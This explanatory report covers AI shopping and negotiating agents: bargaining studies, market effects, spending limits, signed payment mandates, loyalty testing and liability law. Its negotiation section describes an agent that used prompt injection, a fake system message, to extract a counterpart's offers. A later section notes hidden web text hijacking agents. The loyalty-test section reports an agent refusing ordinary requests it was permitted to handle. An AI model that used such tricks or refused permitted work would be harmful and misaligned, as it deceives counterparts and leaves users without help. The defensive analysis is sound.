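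Everyone therefore had the same goal, and differences in taste or attitude to risk shouldn't have mattered. Yet results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. If the AI had bargained equally well for everybody, only its own randomness would have made results differ. The wording of the instructions, which the researchers converted into numbers for analysis, explained 63% of the variation. The writers' own characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about them. Some of the links between these characteristics and results were the opposite of those found when people bargain with each other. Using a better model made "not much of a difference". Imas and colleagues call skill at getting an AI to pursue one's goal "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

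#### Why the two studies disagree

Project Deal tested only one feature of the instructions, how aggressive they were, whereas the 63% figure covers everything people wrote, such as what to offer first, when to concede and when to walk away. Telling an agent to be tough may add little if the instruction doesn't say what to do.

Project Deal's test was also imprecise. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, but the reported p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of about $3.90. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers $2.45, the same amount as having Opus did, without the study detecting it.

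The participants also had different amounts of help. In Project Deal, Claude asked people questions, so they didn't have to write a strategy. This probably reduced the effect of differences in writing skill, which were likely already small among employees of an AI company. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment is consistent with this, since Claude wrote better prompts than the participants did from the same choices.

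How much the model matters may depend on the task. The Camry agents had to agree on a price for one car with a known price range. Project Deal's agents had to find partners among hundreds of listings, judge what odd items were worth and deal with several bidders. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Opus and Haiku were also at opposite ends of Anthropic's range, so two models closer in ability would presumably have produced a smaller gap.

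The results are compatible if a stronger model helps most in messy markets and good instructions help most when people have to write their own. To test this, researchers would need to give several sets of instructions to each of several models in the same market.

### Friendly agents and agents that trick each other

A large competition provides more evidence that instructions matter, because every agent in it ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people around the world to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had every agent negotiate with every other. The agents negotiated as buyer and seller of a chair, as landlord and tenant, and as recruiter and job candidate, with several issues to settle in the last two. They completed more than 180,000 negotiations in total, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t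 tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

When a negotiation covers several issues, both sides can gain. If a landlord cares most about a long lease and a tenant about an early moving date, each can give way on what matters less to them. Agents instructed to be warm and sympathetic created more value in these negotiations and earned more points for themselves, mainly because they reached agreement more often. In the deals that went through, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more.

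In the sofa sale, an agent that wins $100 of the $150 at stake but closes only half its deals earns $50 on average, while a friendlier one that wins $70 and closes nine out of ten earns $63. One competitor, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport and then using what it learned to get a better deal.

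MIT Sloan's summary that warm agents "consistently outperformed" ruthless ones needs some qualification. The overall ranking gave credit for leaving a good impression on the other side, which a person selling a chair to a stranger may not care about. People also wrote their own instructions, so those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with rudeness.

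The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Negotiation teachers have long recommended this preparation, but few people would do it so consistently.

Another agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to an AI in text that it reads. It sent its counterpart a fake system message that asked for its opening, middle and final offers and promised to keep the answers hidden. It then held out for the best offer its counterpart had revealed. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. A buyer's agent that falls for this reveals the $400 limit on the sofa, and the user may then pay close to $400. The trick would also break the rule against deception discussed earlier, as would inventing a rival offer. GPT-4o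 mini is now an old, small model, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

### A market where the first offer wins

In most of these negotiations, the two agents were already paired at the start. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied the whole process from search to payment. They built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. If a customer wanted crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music, for example, their agent searched a directory, messaged restaurants, received offers and paid for one.

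The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, their value is $22. A suitable restaurant that charges $10 gives the customer a utility of $12, while one that charges $8 but has no live music gives −$8. An agent that picks the cheapest menu without asking about the music will often do badly.

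Consumer welfare was the sum of these utilities. When the search returned the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the leading commercial models still beat a rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right menu. This supports the case for letting agents talk to each other, because they can learn things that a listing omits.

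Seeing more businesses made the results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. These agents lacked the ability to compare everything on offer, which is how some economists expect agents to help people.

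The agents also accepted offers too quickly, with every model choosing the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first offer, although the smallest advantage was a ratio of 4.5, with GPT-4.1 hiring the first contractor to make an offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for $20 after one second and another offers it for $15 after three. If agents nearly always take the first offer, the second restaurant would gain more from responding faster than from charging less.

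The agents' preference for first offers may be one of the easier faults to fix. A market could collect offers for, say, 30 seconds and then show them all at once, much like the batch auctions on some financial exchanges. A developer could also have the agent wait for several offers before choosing. The preference appeared in an artificial market, with models from 2024 and 2025, and neither side could learn from earlier purchases, so a customer's agent never discovered that waiting helps.

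### Adviser, coach or delegate

People can also use an AI in a negotiation without letting it run the whole negotiation. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, for example offering seven red chips for three green ones. In each game, they could get a different kind of help from the same AI. The adviser suggested a move, the coach commented on the move a player had planned, and the delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Players chose on every turn whether to use the AI.

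Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, and 21% wanted none of them. This fits Yonder's finding that people are more willing to use an AI that asks permission. These participants had been able to try all three kinds of help.

The groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the largest total gain possible. Access to the delegate added an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. Even the delegate's effect could be due to chance, because its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correcting for the three comparisons. An 8.4-point gain would bring groups to about 62%, but groups made up entirely of AI agents achieved only 59.5% in simulations. People who delegated about half their offers seem unlikely to have done better than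 that, so the estimate is probably too high.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the adviser's weaker results to a "human filter", meaning that people often ignored its advice or made its offers more cautious, while the delegate's offers went through unchanged. But accepted offers made with the AI's help produced about as much value in the adviser games as in the delegate games (3.20 and 3.29 per trade). The larger difference was in offers people made on their own, which produced 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. The delegate may have improved other players' offers, or better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was giving up control. The AI also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left people less time to consider its advice. The study provides stronger evidence that people prefer to keep control than that keeping it costs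 them money.

### Effects on whole markets

An agent that gets its user a better deal can still make the market worse for others. Researchers have observed parts of the four effects below, but mostly in experiments or in markets where people shop for themselves.

| Effect | Observed so far | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | AI makes it cheap to send many tailored job applications | Agents swamp sellers with offers and requests for quotes |
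| Hidden prices | Online sellers obscure prices from human shoppers | Sellers find ways to obscure them from agents |
| Reliance on one model | In simulations, agents using the same model favour the same products | Many users compete for the same few options |
| Unequal agents | In experiments, weaker agents get worse prices | People with weaker agents fall further behind |

#### Congestion

Shahidi and colleagues use job applications as their example of congestion. When AI can write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort from the applicant, each applicant has a reason to send more of them. Employers then spend longer screening and find it harder to pick the right person. The letter also becomes a much weaker sign of interest, because sending one no longer takes effort.

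The same could happen with requests for quotes. Suppose 1,000 households each need a plumber, and each household's agent asks for ten quotes instead of the two the household would have asked for itself. If a quote takes a plumber 15 minutes and a plumber's time costs $40 an hour, the 8,000 extra quotes cost $80,000, or $80 per job. Comparing ten quotes might save each household $50, but if plumbers raise their prices to cover the extra work, each household ends up $30 worse off. No single household has a reason to ask for fewer quotes, because it gets the whole benefit of its own extra quotes while the other 999 share nearly all of the cost.

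A $10 fee per quote would make each household pay for the work it causes. Shahidi and colleagues expect more charges of this kind. They give an early example from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and now lets them charge AI agents that crawl their pages. Plumbers could also reduce the cost of quoting by having their own agents prepare quotes for jobs that don't need a visit.

#### Hidden prices

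The internet largely failed to push every seller of a product towards the same low price, although many economists expected it to because anyone could compare prices. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009), Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison studied sellers of computer memory on a price-comparison site. Some sellers attracted customers with a very cheap, low-quality product and then persuaded them to buy a better, more profitable one.

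Shahidi and colleagues predict that companies may hide prices in more sophisticated ways as agents get better at comparing them. A seller could split a price into fees that depend on the customer's answers, or reveal it only after learning the customer's budget. An agent is less likely than a person to give up on this process, but it may give away information about the customer. If sellers learn what each customer would pay, they can charge different people different prices. Agents could respond by keeping some of their users' preferences secret, though this would make it harder for a seller to suggest the right product.

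#### Many buyers using one model

If thousands of people ask the same model for a good flat near the station, their agents may all pursue the same few flats. Each agent's choice may be sensible for its own user, but most of those users will miss out while similar flats get no enquiries. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that existing technical standards let agents reach a service, pay for it and prove their identity, but don't determine who gets something that many agents request at once.

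Agents will make more similar choices when their users tell them less. Allouah and colleagues' simulated shoppers had almost no instructions and bought mostly a few products. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote detailed strategies for their agents, and the results varied widely. Vague requests for everyday goods are therefore more likely to cause crowding than carefully planned negotiations. The risk also grows if a few companies supply most agents, which Shahidi and colleagues think likely if successful providers need to build their own models.

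#### Unequal access to good agents

Shahidi and colleagues think some providers may offer a limited free agent alongside a better paid one. Even a 2% difference in the price the agents negotiate would be $400 on a $20,000 car. Someone who knew this could pay for the better agent for a month, then switch back. But people have no reason to switch if they don't notice that their agent is weaker, as seems to have happened in Project Deal.

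Bargaining is already unequal, because wealthy people can hire lawyers and buyers' agents, and some people haggle better than others. Cheap AI agents could narrow these gaps, even if richer people had better ones. The results on machine fluency make this less certain, because people who write poor instructions may get worse deals even with a good model. An agent that interviews its user, as Claude did in Project Deal, could help these people.

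Fixed prices currently limit how much people lose by having an agent that bargains badly. In a supermarket, a shopper with a weak agent pays the same for milk as everyone else, so bargaining skill matters mainly for homes, cars, rents, wages and used goods. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it worthwhile to negotiate over small purchases too. If shops replaced price tags with negotiation, people with weak agents could pay more than others for groceries as well.

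## How can an agent be built and limited so that it decides as its user expects?

A developer can improve how an agent chooses, but even a well-designed agent will sometimes misjudge what a particular person wants, so it also matters to limit the damage from bad choices.

### Training a model on a utility function

If a developer knows exactly what an agent should value, they can write it as a formula and train the model on choices that follow the formula. Buchanan and Foster did this for attitudes to risk. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did it for dealings with other people. They trained one version of GPT-4o to care only about its own payoff and another to maximise

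utility = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given how the other player is likely to act) + κ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy),

with κ equal to 0.5. The last term puts a number on Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way.

The training data came from a game in which one player chooses whether to cooperate, and the other sees that choice before choosing. In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the defector gets 90. After a partner has cooperated, the selfish agent defects, because 90 is more than 81. The moral agent also considers what would happen if both players used its strategy. They would get 81 each if both returned cooperation, but an average of 62 if whoever went second always defected. Under the study's assumptions about how people play, the full formula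 gives about 65 for returning cooperation and 57 for defecting, so the moral agent cooperates.

Each version learned from only 400 such games. Lu and colleagues calculated the right answers from the formula, so they needed no human ratings. Before training, GPT-4o returned cooperation 98% of the time and hardly reacted to the payoffs, whereas people returned it 31% of the time. After training, the selfish version never returned it, and the moral version returned it 89% of the time. Describing either set of values in a prompt worked much less well, because GPT-4o still mostly cooperated.

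The training also affected how the agents set prices, which neither version had practised. When pairs of agents sold competing products and the prompt stressed long-run profit, the untrained pair charged an average of 1.84, the selfish pair 1.73 and the moral pair 1.64. The price would be 1.47 under full competition and 1.93 under a monopoly. These averages come from only three runs per pair. Customers would be better off with the moral agents, but a shop owner who wanted the most profit wouldn't choose them.

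The trained agents didn't always follow their formula. The selfish version cooperated every time it went first, even when its own stated expectations favored defecting. In one game, those expectations made cooperating worth about 28 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many of the training games rewarded cooperating first.

The selfish version also gave odd answers about self-driving cars. Its willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians was 87.5% with a coworker on board and 20% with a relative. A buyer who cared about the relative should want a car that protects its passengers, but the agent's willingness to buy that car was zero. None of the 400 games involved relatives, so a developer who trains an agent this way still has to test it on the decisions it will make.

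Training a model on a formula takes few resources, and it corrects defaults that don't reflect what the user values. But the right formula is hard to write. A developer could write one for a simple choice between lotteries, but not for every traveller who might use the agent.

### An agent that is unsure what its user wants

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed what researchers now call an assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In this game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and updates these probabilities from what the person says and does.

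In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the same four researchers showed why such a machine has a reason to let the person stop it. Their argument also applies to shopping. Suppose an agent is considering a nonrefundable $600 ticket. It estimates a 90% chance that the ticket would leave the user $100 better off, and a 10% chance that the user can't travel that day and would lose the $600. The expected results are:

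- buying at once: 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $600 = $30
- not buying: $0
- asking first: 0.9 × $100 = $90, because the user turns down the useless ticket.

Asking the user before buying tickets is worth $60 more than buying them at once. The agent asks without being specifically programmed to, because it aims to serve the user and is uncertain what the user wants.

The agent loses this reason to defer if it is certain of what the user wants. That does no harm when the agent is right, but Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine with mistaken assumptions about a person's preferences can stop deferring while it is still wrong. For example, if the developer never included "can't travel that day" among the possibilities the agent considers, the agent would buy the ticket without asking.

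Unreliable answers also weaken the agent's reason to ask. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the ticket is good or bad, asking is worth $90 − $150e. If e is above 40%, the agent does better by buying at once. The inconvenience of being interrupted can also outweigh the benefit to the user. The argument for asking also assumes that the agent aims to maximize the user's utility. An agent whose only goal was a $30 commission would get $30 by buying at once and an average of $27 by asking, so it would never ask.

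The evidence for assistance games is mostly mathematical. Today's language-model agents don't usually keep explicit probabilities for everything their user might want, and a developer would struggle to list all the possibilities. The closest working example so far is CAPE, a question-asking system by Bose and colleagues, but its users were simulated.

### When should the agent ask?

An agent can use the same reasoning without a full model of its user. It should ask when

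p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the user would reject the choice if they understood it, L is what the mistake would cost them, q is the chance that they notice the problem when asked, and c is the cost of interrupting them. The $60 in the ticket example is p × L for a user who always notices. The rule assumes that users don't reject good choices by accident.

Here it is for two purchases, with invented figures. Answering takes two minutes, which the user values at $1.

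| | Refundable $20 item | Nonrefundable $600 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the user would reject it (p) | 15% | 5% |
| Chance the user notices (q) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss (L) | $4, for returning it | $600 |
| p × q × L | $0.48 | $24 |
| What the agent should do | Buy | Ask |

The refund matters as much as the price. If the shop didn't accept returns, the loss on the $20 item would be $20 and asking would be worth $2.40, so the agent should ask.

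Agents may estimate p badly, but this hardly matters for expensive, irreversible purchases. Asking about the ticket is worthwhile unless the chance of rejection is below about one in 480, so even a very overconfident agent should ask. A developer could therefore skip the estimate and have the agent always ask before any nonrefundable purchase above, say, $100.

Now suppose the agent also asks before every $20 item. The user gets used to tapping "approve" and notices only 3% of problems. Asking about the ticket is then worth 0.05 × 0.03 × $600 = $0.90, which is less than the cost of the interruption. Under the formula, the agent should now buy without asking, although this user still loses an average of $30 per ticket bought, compared with $6 for an attentive user who is asked.

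The remedy is for the agent to ask about fewer small things. A needless question takes two minutes and also makes the next important question less effective. If ten needless questions reduce q from 80% to 70%, they add $3 to the expected loss on the next ticket.

People do click through warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, studied more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users ignored about 70% of the warnings about a site's encryption certificate, and Firefox users ignored 33%. The two groups of users may differ, but so did the design of the warnings, and the designer of a shopping agent has similar choices to make. A prompt such as "Nonrefundable, with a 14-hour layover. Buy it?" shows the user what is most likely to be wrong, while "Approve $600 flight?" is easy to tap without thinking.

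### Limits that the agent can't change

Limits enforced by software outside the language model can work even if the agent misreads or ignores its instructions. In one bargaining study described earlier, agents ignored the budgets they were given. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* describes a card from the financial company Mercury that has a spending limit. Only a person can create the card, the agent can't raise its limit, and the card declines any charge above it.

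A spending cap limits the loss from any kind of mistake, whether the agent misreads a request or follows an instruction hidden on a web page. It doesn't improve the agent's choices below the cap, and a cap of $150 per purchase wouldn't stop an agent from making 20 purchases of $149, though a cap on total monthly spending would. A cap can also block a purchase the user wants, such as flour that costs $10.01 when the cap is $10 and the shop is about to close.

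A list of permitted sellers keeps the agent away from fake shops. Software can reliably check whether a seller is on the list, but how well the list protects the user depends on which sellers it includes. If it includes a marketplace such as Amazon, it may also let in thousands of smaller sellers that the user has never heard of. The agent will also miss cheaper offers from sellers not on the list, and new shops will find it harder to win customers.

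An expiry date on a mandate keeps an agent from acting on old instructions. A traveller who authorises an agent to book a summer flight, for example, may have changed their plans by July. It also prevents a thief from using the mandate after it expires. However, the user has to renew the mandate, and may miss a discount that appears a day after it expires.

Cooling-off periods give users time to catch their own rash requests and the agent's mistakes, but they help only users who review their purchases. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that had to let American customers cancel within a few days, and most said that customers rarely or never did. Perhaps few customers had regrets or few got round to cancelling. A delay before payment may work better if the agent also sends a reminder, but a ticket could sell out while the user waits.

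Reversible payment reduces L in the formula above, so the agent can act more often without asking. Suppose a fully refundable version of the $600 ticket costs $660. The extra $60 is worth paying if there is more than about a 9% chance ($60 ÷ $660) that the user will reject the ticket. As with a cooling-off period, the user still has to notice the mistake before the refund deadline.

A record of the agent's reasons helps users and investigators find mistakes that the limits didn't prevent. The agent's own explanation can leave out what influenced the choice, as it usually did in Priyanshu and colleagues' trials, so a better record would also list the options the agent saw, the personal files it opened and any commission its provider stood to earn. Such a record contains sensitive information, and few users will read it unless something has gone wrong.

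### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts several of these limits into a form that shops and payment companies can check. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of someone who wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. The purchase works as follows:

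1. The agent repeats the task back to the user. A screen run by ordinary software shows the terms, and the user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. No language model may control this screen, since it could show one thing and have the user sign another.
2. The approval creates two signed "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable products and shops, and the payment mandate sets the budget and the means of payment. Both can carry an expiry time.
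3. When the price falls, the shop sends the agent a signed basket. The agent signs two "closed" mandates that apply only to this basket.
4. The shop's software checks the basket against the user's terms. The company that holds the card details checks the payment terms, and releases a payment credential only if they match.
5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, which either side can later use as evidence.

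If the user is present, they approve the final basket directly. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates last only as long as the task needs, and a sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour. A user waiting for a discount would need a much longer one.

Signatures are a well-tested way to detect forgery and tampering, so mandates should stop an agent from buying outside their terms and make it harder for anyone to deny what the user approved. But shops and payment companies have to build and run the checks. Mandates also work poorly for vague requests, because the checkout mandate identifies particular products. A request for "comfortable shoes for a wedding" gives the shop's software nothing to check, so the shop can make the user come back and confirm.

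#### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose a user lets an agent buy shoes from either of two shops, and the agent pays $99 at one when the other sells the same pair for $79. Every signature is valid and the purchase meets every condition, but the user has paid $20 too much. UCP, the commerce standard that AP2 works with, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. Neither mandate ensures that the agent compares prices. AP2 also lets the agent's developer decide how the agent works out what the user wants.

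An attacker can exploit this gap before anyone signs. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) analyses the current version of AP2 and concludes that valid signatures don't guarantee a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information the agent relied on. For example, a false product description could lead the agent to put the wrong shoes in the mandate. The user might catch the error when the agent repeats the task back, but one who approves out of habit would sign anyway.

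#### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard introduced a virtual card for agents in September 2026, as Sataua reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026). Cardholders can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before each purchase. A system called Verifiable Intent records who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy. Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* describes a similar service for businesses, which set a spending limit before their agents start making payments.

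Mastercard also wants agents to pay with a token for the card the user chose, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A token is a substitute card number, so an agent or shop that leaks it doesn't expose the real number. Visa said in September that it was still deploying its own scheme, Intelligent Commerce. In November, it launched a new version of its wallet for agents, as PYMNTS reports in *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

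These controls address the same failures as AP2's mandates and have the same blind spot. They may also not be enough to persuade shoppers to let an AI buy without their approval. Sataua cites a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide in which only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would do so under conditions set in advance. That is well below the 20% in Yonder's survey, which asked about personal finance.

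### Limiting what the agent knows

Under AP2, the shopping agent never sees the full card details, and the shop sees only the conditions it needs to check. This protects users from theft and from sellers who would raise the price after learning the budget. It doesn't stop an agent from choosing more expensive products for a user who looks rich. Hiding financial data nearly eliminated that problem in trials by Priyanshu and colleagues.

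An agent with no information about its user's finances can't account for rent due on Friday. A bank could calculate how much the user can safely spend this week and give the agent only that number. The agent would then have a spending limit of, say, $300, but no information about whether the user earns $30,000 or $300,000 a year. It would still be worse at decisions that depend on the details, such as whether to pay off a loan early.

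The same approach could protect a buyer's agent bargaining over a sofa. Separate software could store the $400 limit and report to the agent only whether an offer is acceptable. A hidden instruction from the seller then couldn't make the agent reveal the limit, because the agent wouldn't have it. The agent might bargain worse, though, because it couldn't plan its concessions around the limit.

### Testing for loyalty

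Spending limits and signatures can't show whether an agent favours its provider. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab are developing ways to measure this in their Loyal Agents project. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes a loyal agent as one that puts the user's interests first and resists hidden kickbacks. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* announces plans for an open, neutral rating service.

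*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reports an early test that the Stanford side commissioned. The agent was GPT-4o mini, with a written contract that set out duties such as loyalty and disclosure. A permissions file allowed it, for example, to spend up to $200 per purchase and to buy only from Apple and Amazon. The test had 47 scenarios, 40 of them about consumers. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with a description of what a loyal agent should do.

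The agent passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios. It failed the other seven because it refused requests it should have handled, though one of these is debatable because the request was for a credit report on a named person. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the agent replied that valuations were outside its authority. It also refused to recommend a restaurant because its approved sellers were Apple and Amazon. It had treated a limit on purchases as a limit on everything, so adding restrictions can make an agent less useful even for tasks those restrictions don't cover.

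The test provides much less evidence about loyalty. Only two consumer scenarios included a conflict of interest. The agent passed both, but in one it recommended televisions without clearly disclosing any affiliate links, even though the scenario required disclosure. Even two perfect answers would prove little, because an agent that failed three-quarters of such tests would still pass two in a row about 6% of the time. The agent also got full marks for letting users confirm purchases, but refusals and answers that involved no purchase counted as passes. Greenwood presents the results as a baseline for the method. They don't certify any product, and nobody has yet applied the test to an agent that people can use.

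A stronger test would change only which product's maker pays a commission, much as Wu and colleagues did with flights. Suppose an agent recommends cleaner B in 40 of 100 trials when neither maker pays, and in 52 of 100 when B's maker does. That difference could be chance, but the same percentages over 1,000 trials each would be clear evidence that the commission affects the agent's choice. Thousands of trials on several agents would cost money, and for the results to be independent, someone other than the providers would have to pay.

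An agent that passes a test before release may not stay loyal to its user. A model's preferences can change while its name stays the same, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's did, and a provider can add a sponsor to an agent's instructions overnight. Testers would have to repeat their requests every few weeks and keep some of them secret so developers couldn't train for them. They would also have to shop through ordinary accounts, because a provider that recognised a tester could turn off the sponsorship for that account.

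## Who is legally responsible for what the agent does?

Spending caps, mandates and loyalty tests won't prevent every bad purchase, so someone has to bear the loss when one happens. Suppose a user asks an agent to spend at most $600 on a lens for their Nikon camera. The agent pays $580 for a lens that fits only Canon cameras, from a shop that accepts no returns. The user could ask the shop, the bank or the agent's provider to reimburse them, and each might refuse.

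Nobody can sue the agent itself. Mills cites statements by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, that AI systems have no legal personality. They don't have it under American or EU law either.

Who pays depends largely on why the wrong lens arrived. The table shows the likely answer for a user who paid by card.

| What went wrong | United States | Britain and the EU |
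|---|---|---|
| The request was vague, or the agent misread it | Usually the user pays | The shop refunds the price if the user cancels in time |
| The listing wrongly said the lens fits a Nikon | The shop pays, or the card issuer after a dispute | The shop pays, and in Britain the user can also claim from a credit card issuer |
| A thief stole the card details from the agent | The card issuer pays most or all of it | The card issuer pays most or all of it |
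| Hidden text on a web page tricked the agent | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the user may be able to cancel |

### Does the contract bind the user?

In the US, a contract made by an AI agent probably binds the person it acts for. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. As the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains, the Act lets two computer programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. New York hasn't adopted the Act, but a federal law has a similar effect there if the program's action is legally attributable to the person.

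The Act also lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with a shop's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct the error and they report it promptly. This is unlikely to help with the lens, because most checkouts show the order before payment, and because the agent made the error while the Act refers to errors made by an individual.

English courts would probably reach the same result without a special statute. They ask whether a reasonable person in the shop's position would think the customer had agreed, and a completed checkout looks like agreement to a shop that never saw the instruction about the Nikon. The user could escape the contract if the shop knew about the mistake, but in an automated sale there may be nobody at the shop who knows.

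Singapore's highest court considered that problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading software sold ether for about 250 times its market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the contracts were binding. It looked at what the seller's programmer had known when writing the software, and found that he hadn't been trying to exploit anyone's mistake. The decision doesn't bind English courts, but it relies on similar principles. A shop that designed its pages to confuse AI buyers would be in a weaker position than the seller in that case.

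### When "no returns" doesn't count

British and EU customers usually have a simpler option. If they buy ordinary goods online from a business, they can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whatever the shop's returns policy. They may have to pay return postage. Since June 2026, EU rules have also required online sellers to provide an electronic cancellation function, which an agent could presumably use.

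The right doesn't cover flights, hotel bookings for particular dates, concert tickets or custom-made goods. If an agent books the wrong flight, the user can therefore lose the whole fare, whereas returning the wrong lens costs only the postage. US law gives buyers no general right to return online purchases, and the federal cooling-off rule mainly covers sales made at home or at temporary locations.

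The right to cancel makes shops pay for mistakes they didn't cause. Suppose agents raise the share of lenses that customers return by two percentage points, and each return costs the shop $60. The extra cost is $1.20 per lens sold, which the shop can spread across all its customers. That seems tolerable for lenses, but a shop might try to block agents if the customers who use them return far more of what they buy.

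Shops must also tell customers about the right to cancel. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association conference asked whether giving legally required information only to an agent is enough. In Britain and the EU, a shop that fails to explain the right can face cancellations for up to a further year, and that could include a shop that told only the agent.

### Did the user authorise the payment?

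Banks generally have to refund unauthorised payments. The user authorised the agent, but not this lens.

In the United States, Regulation E limits how much customers can lose to unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. The limit is $50 if they report the problem within two days of discovering it and $500 if they report it later but within 60 days. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorised. But the limits don't normally apply when a customer gives someone a card and that person spends more than they were supposed to. If a man lends his card to a friend to buy milk and the friend buys a television, the man has to pay for it unless he had already told the bank that the friend could no longer use the card. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, has a $50 limit and a similar exception for anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card.

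The Consumer Bankers Association warns that these exceptions may also cover AI agents. It represents banks, which would benefit from that reading, but the reading is hard to avoid when the agent makes an honest mistake. Regulation E counts a payment as unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it. If the agent counts as such a person, the user still pays for the lens because they gave the agent the card. If the agent is only a tool, the user pays because they made the payment themselves.

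A user whose agent was hijacked has a better argument. Regulation E protects customers when a criminal obtains their card through fraud, and a criminal who uses hidden text to take control of an agent has done something similar. But the criminal never had the card, and the user chose to give it to the agent. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for AI purchases "murky", and they are probably least clear in this case.

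The bank may also lack the evidence to tell these cases apart. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The signed mandates described earlier would supply that evidence, but they wouldn't by themselves make the bank pay.

#### British and EU payment rules

In Britain and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. A customer who gave an agent standing authority to shop may have consented to such a series. If they didn't consent, the bank must refund the payment, usually minus no more than £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU. Customers can lose this protection if they were grossly negligent with their security details, and a bank might argue that giving an agent the password counts as gross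 negligence.

Another rule might help a user whose agent overpays. When a customer approves a payment through a shop without specifying the exact amount, and the shop takes more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer can ask for a refund within eight weeks. A mandate to spend "up to $600" doesn't specify an exact amount, so a user whose agent paid $580 for a lens that normally costs $80 could try to get a refund under this rule. The rule wouldn't help if the lens was fairly priced but didn't fit.

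British credit card customers can claim from the card issuer as well as the shop when the shop breaks its contract or misdescribes an item costing more than £100. This covers a false listing but not an agent's misreading of a correct one.

#### What banks are telling customers

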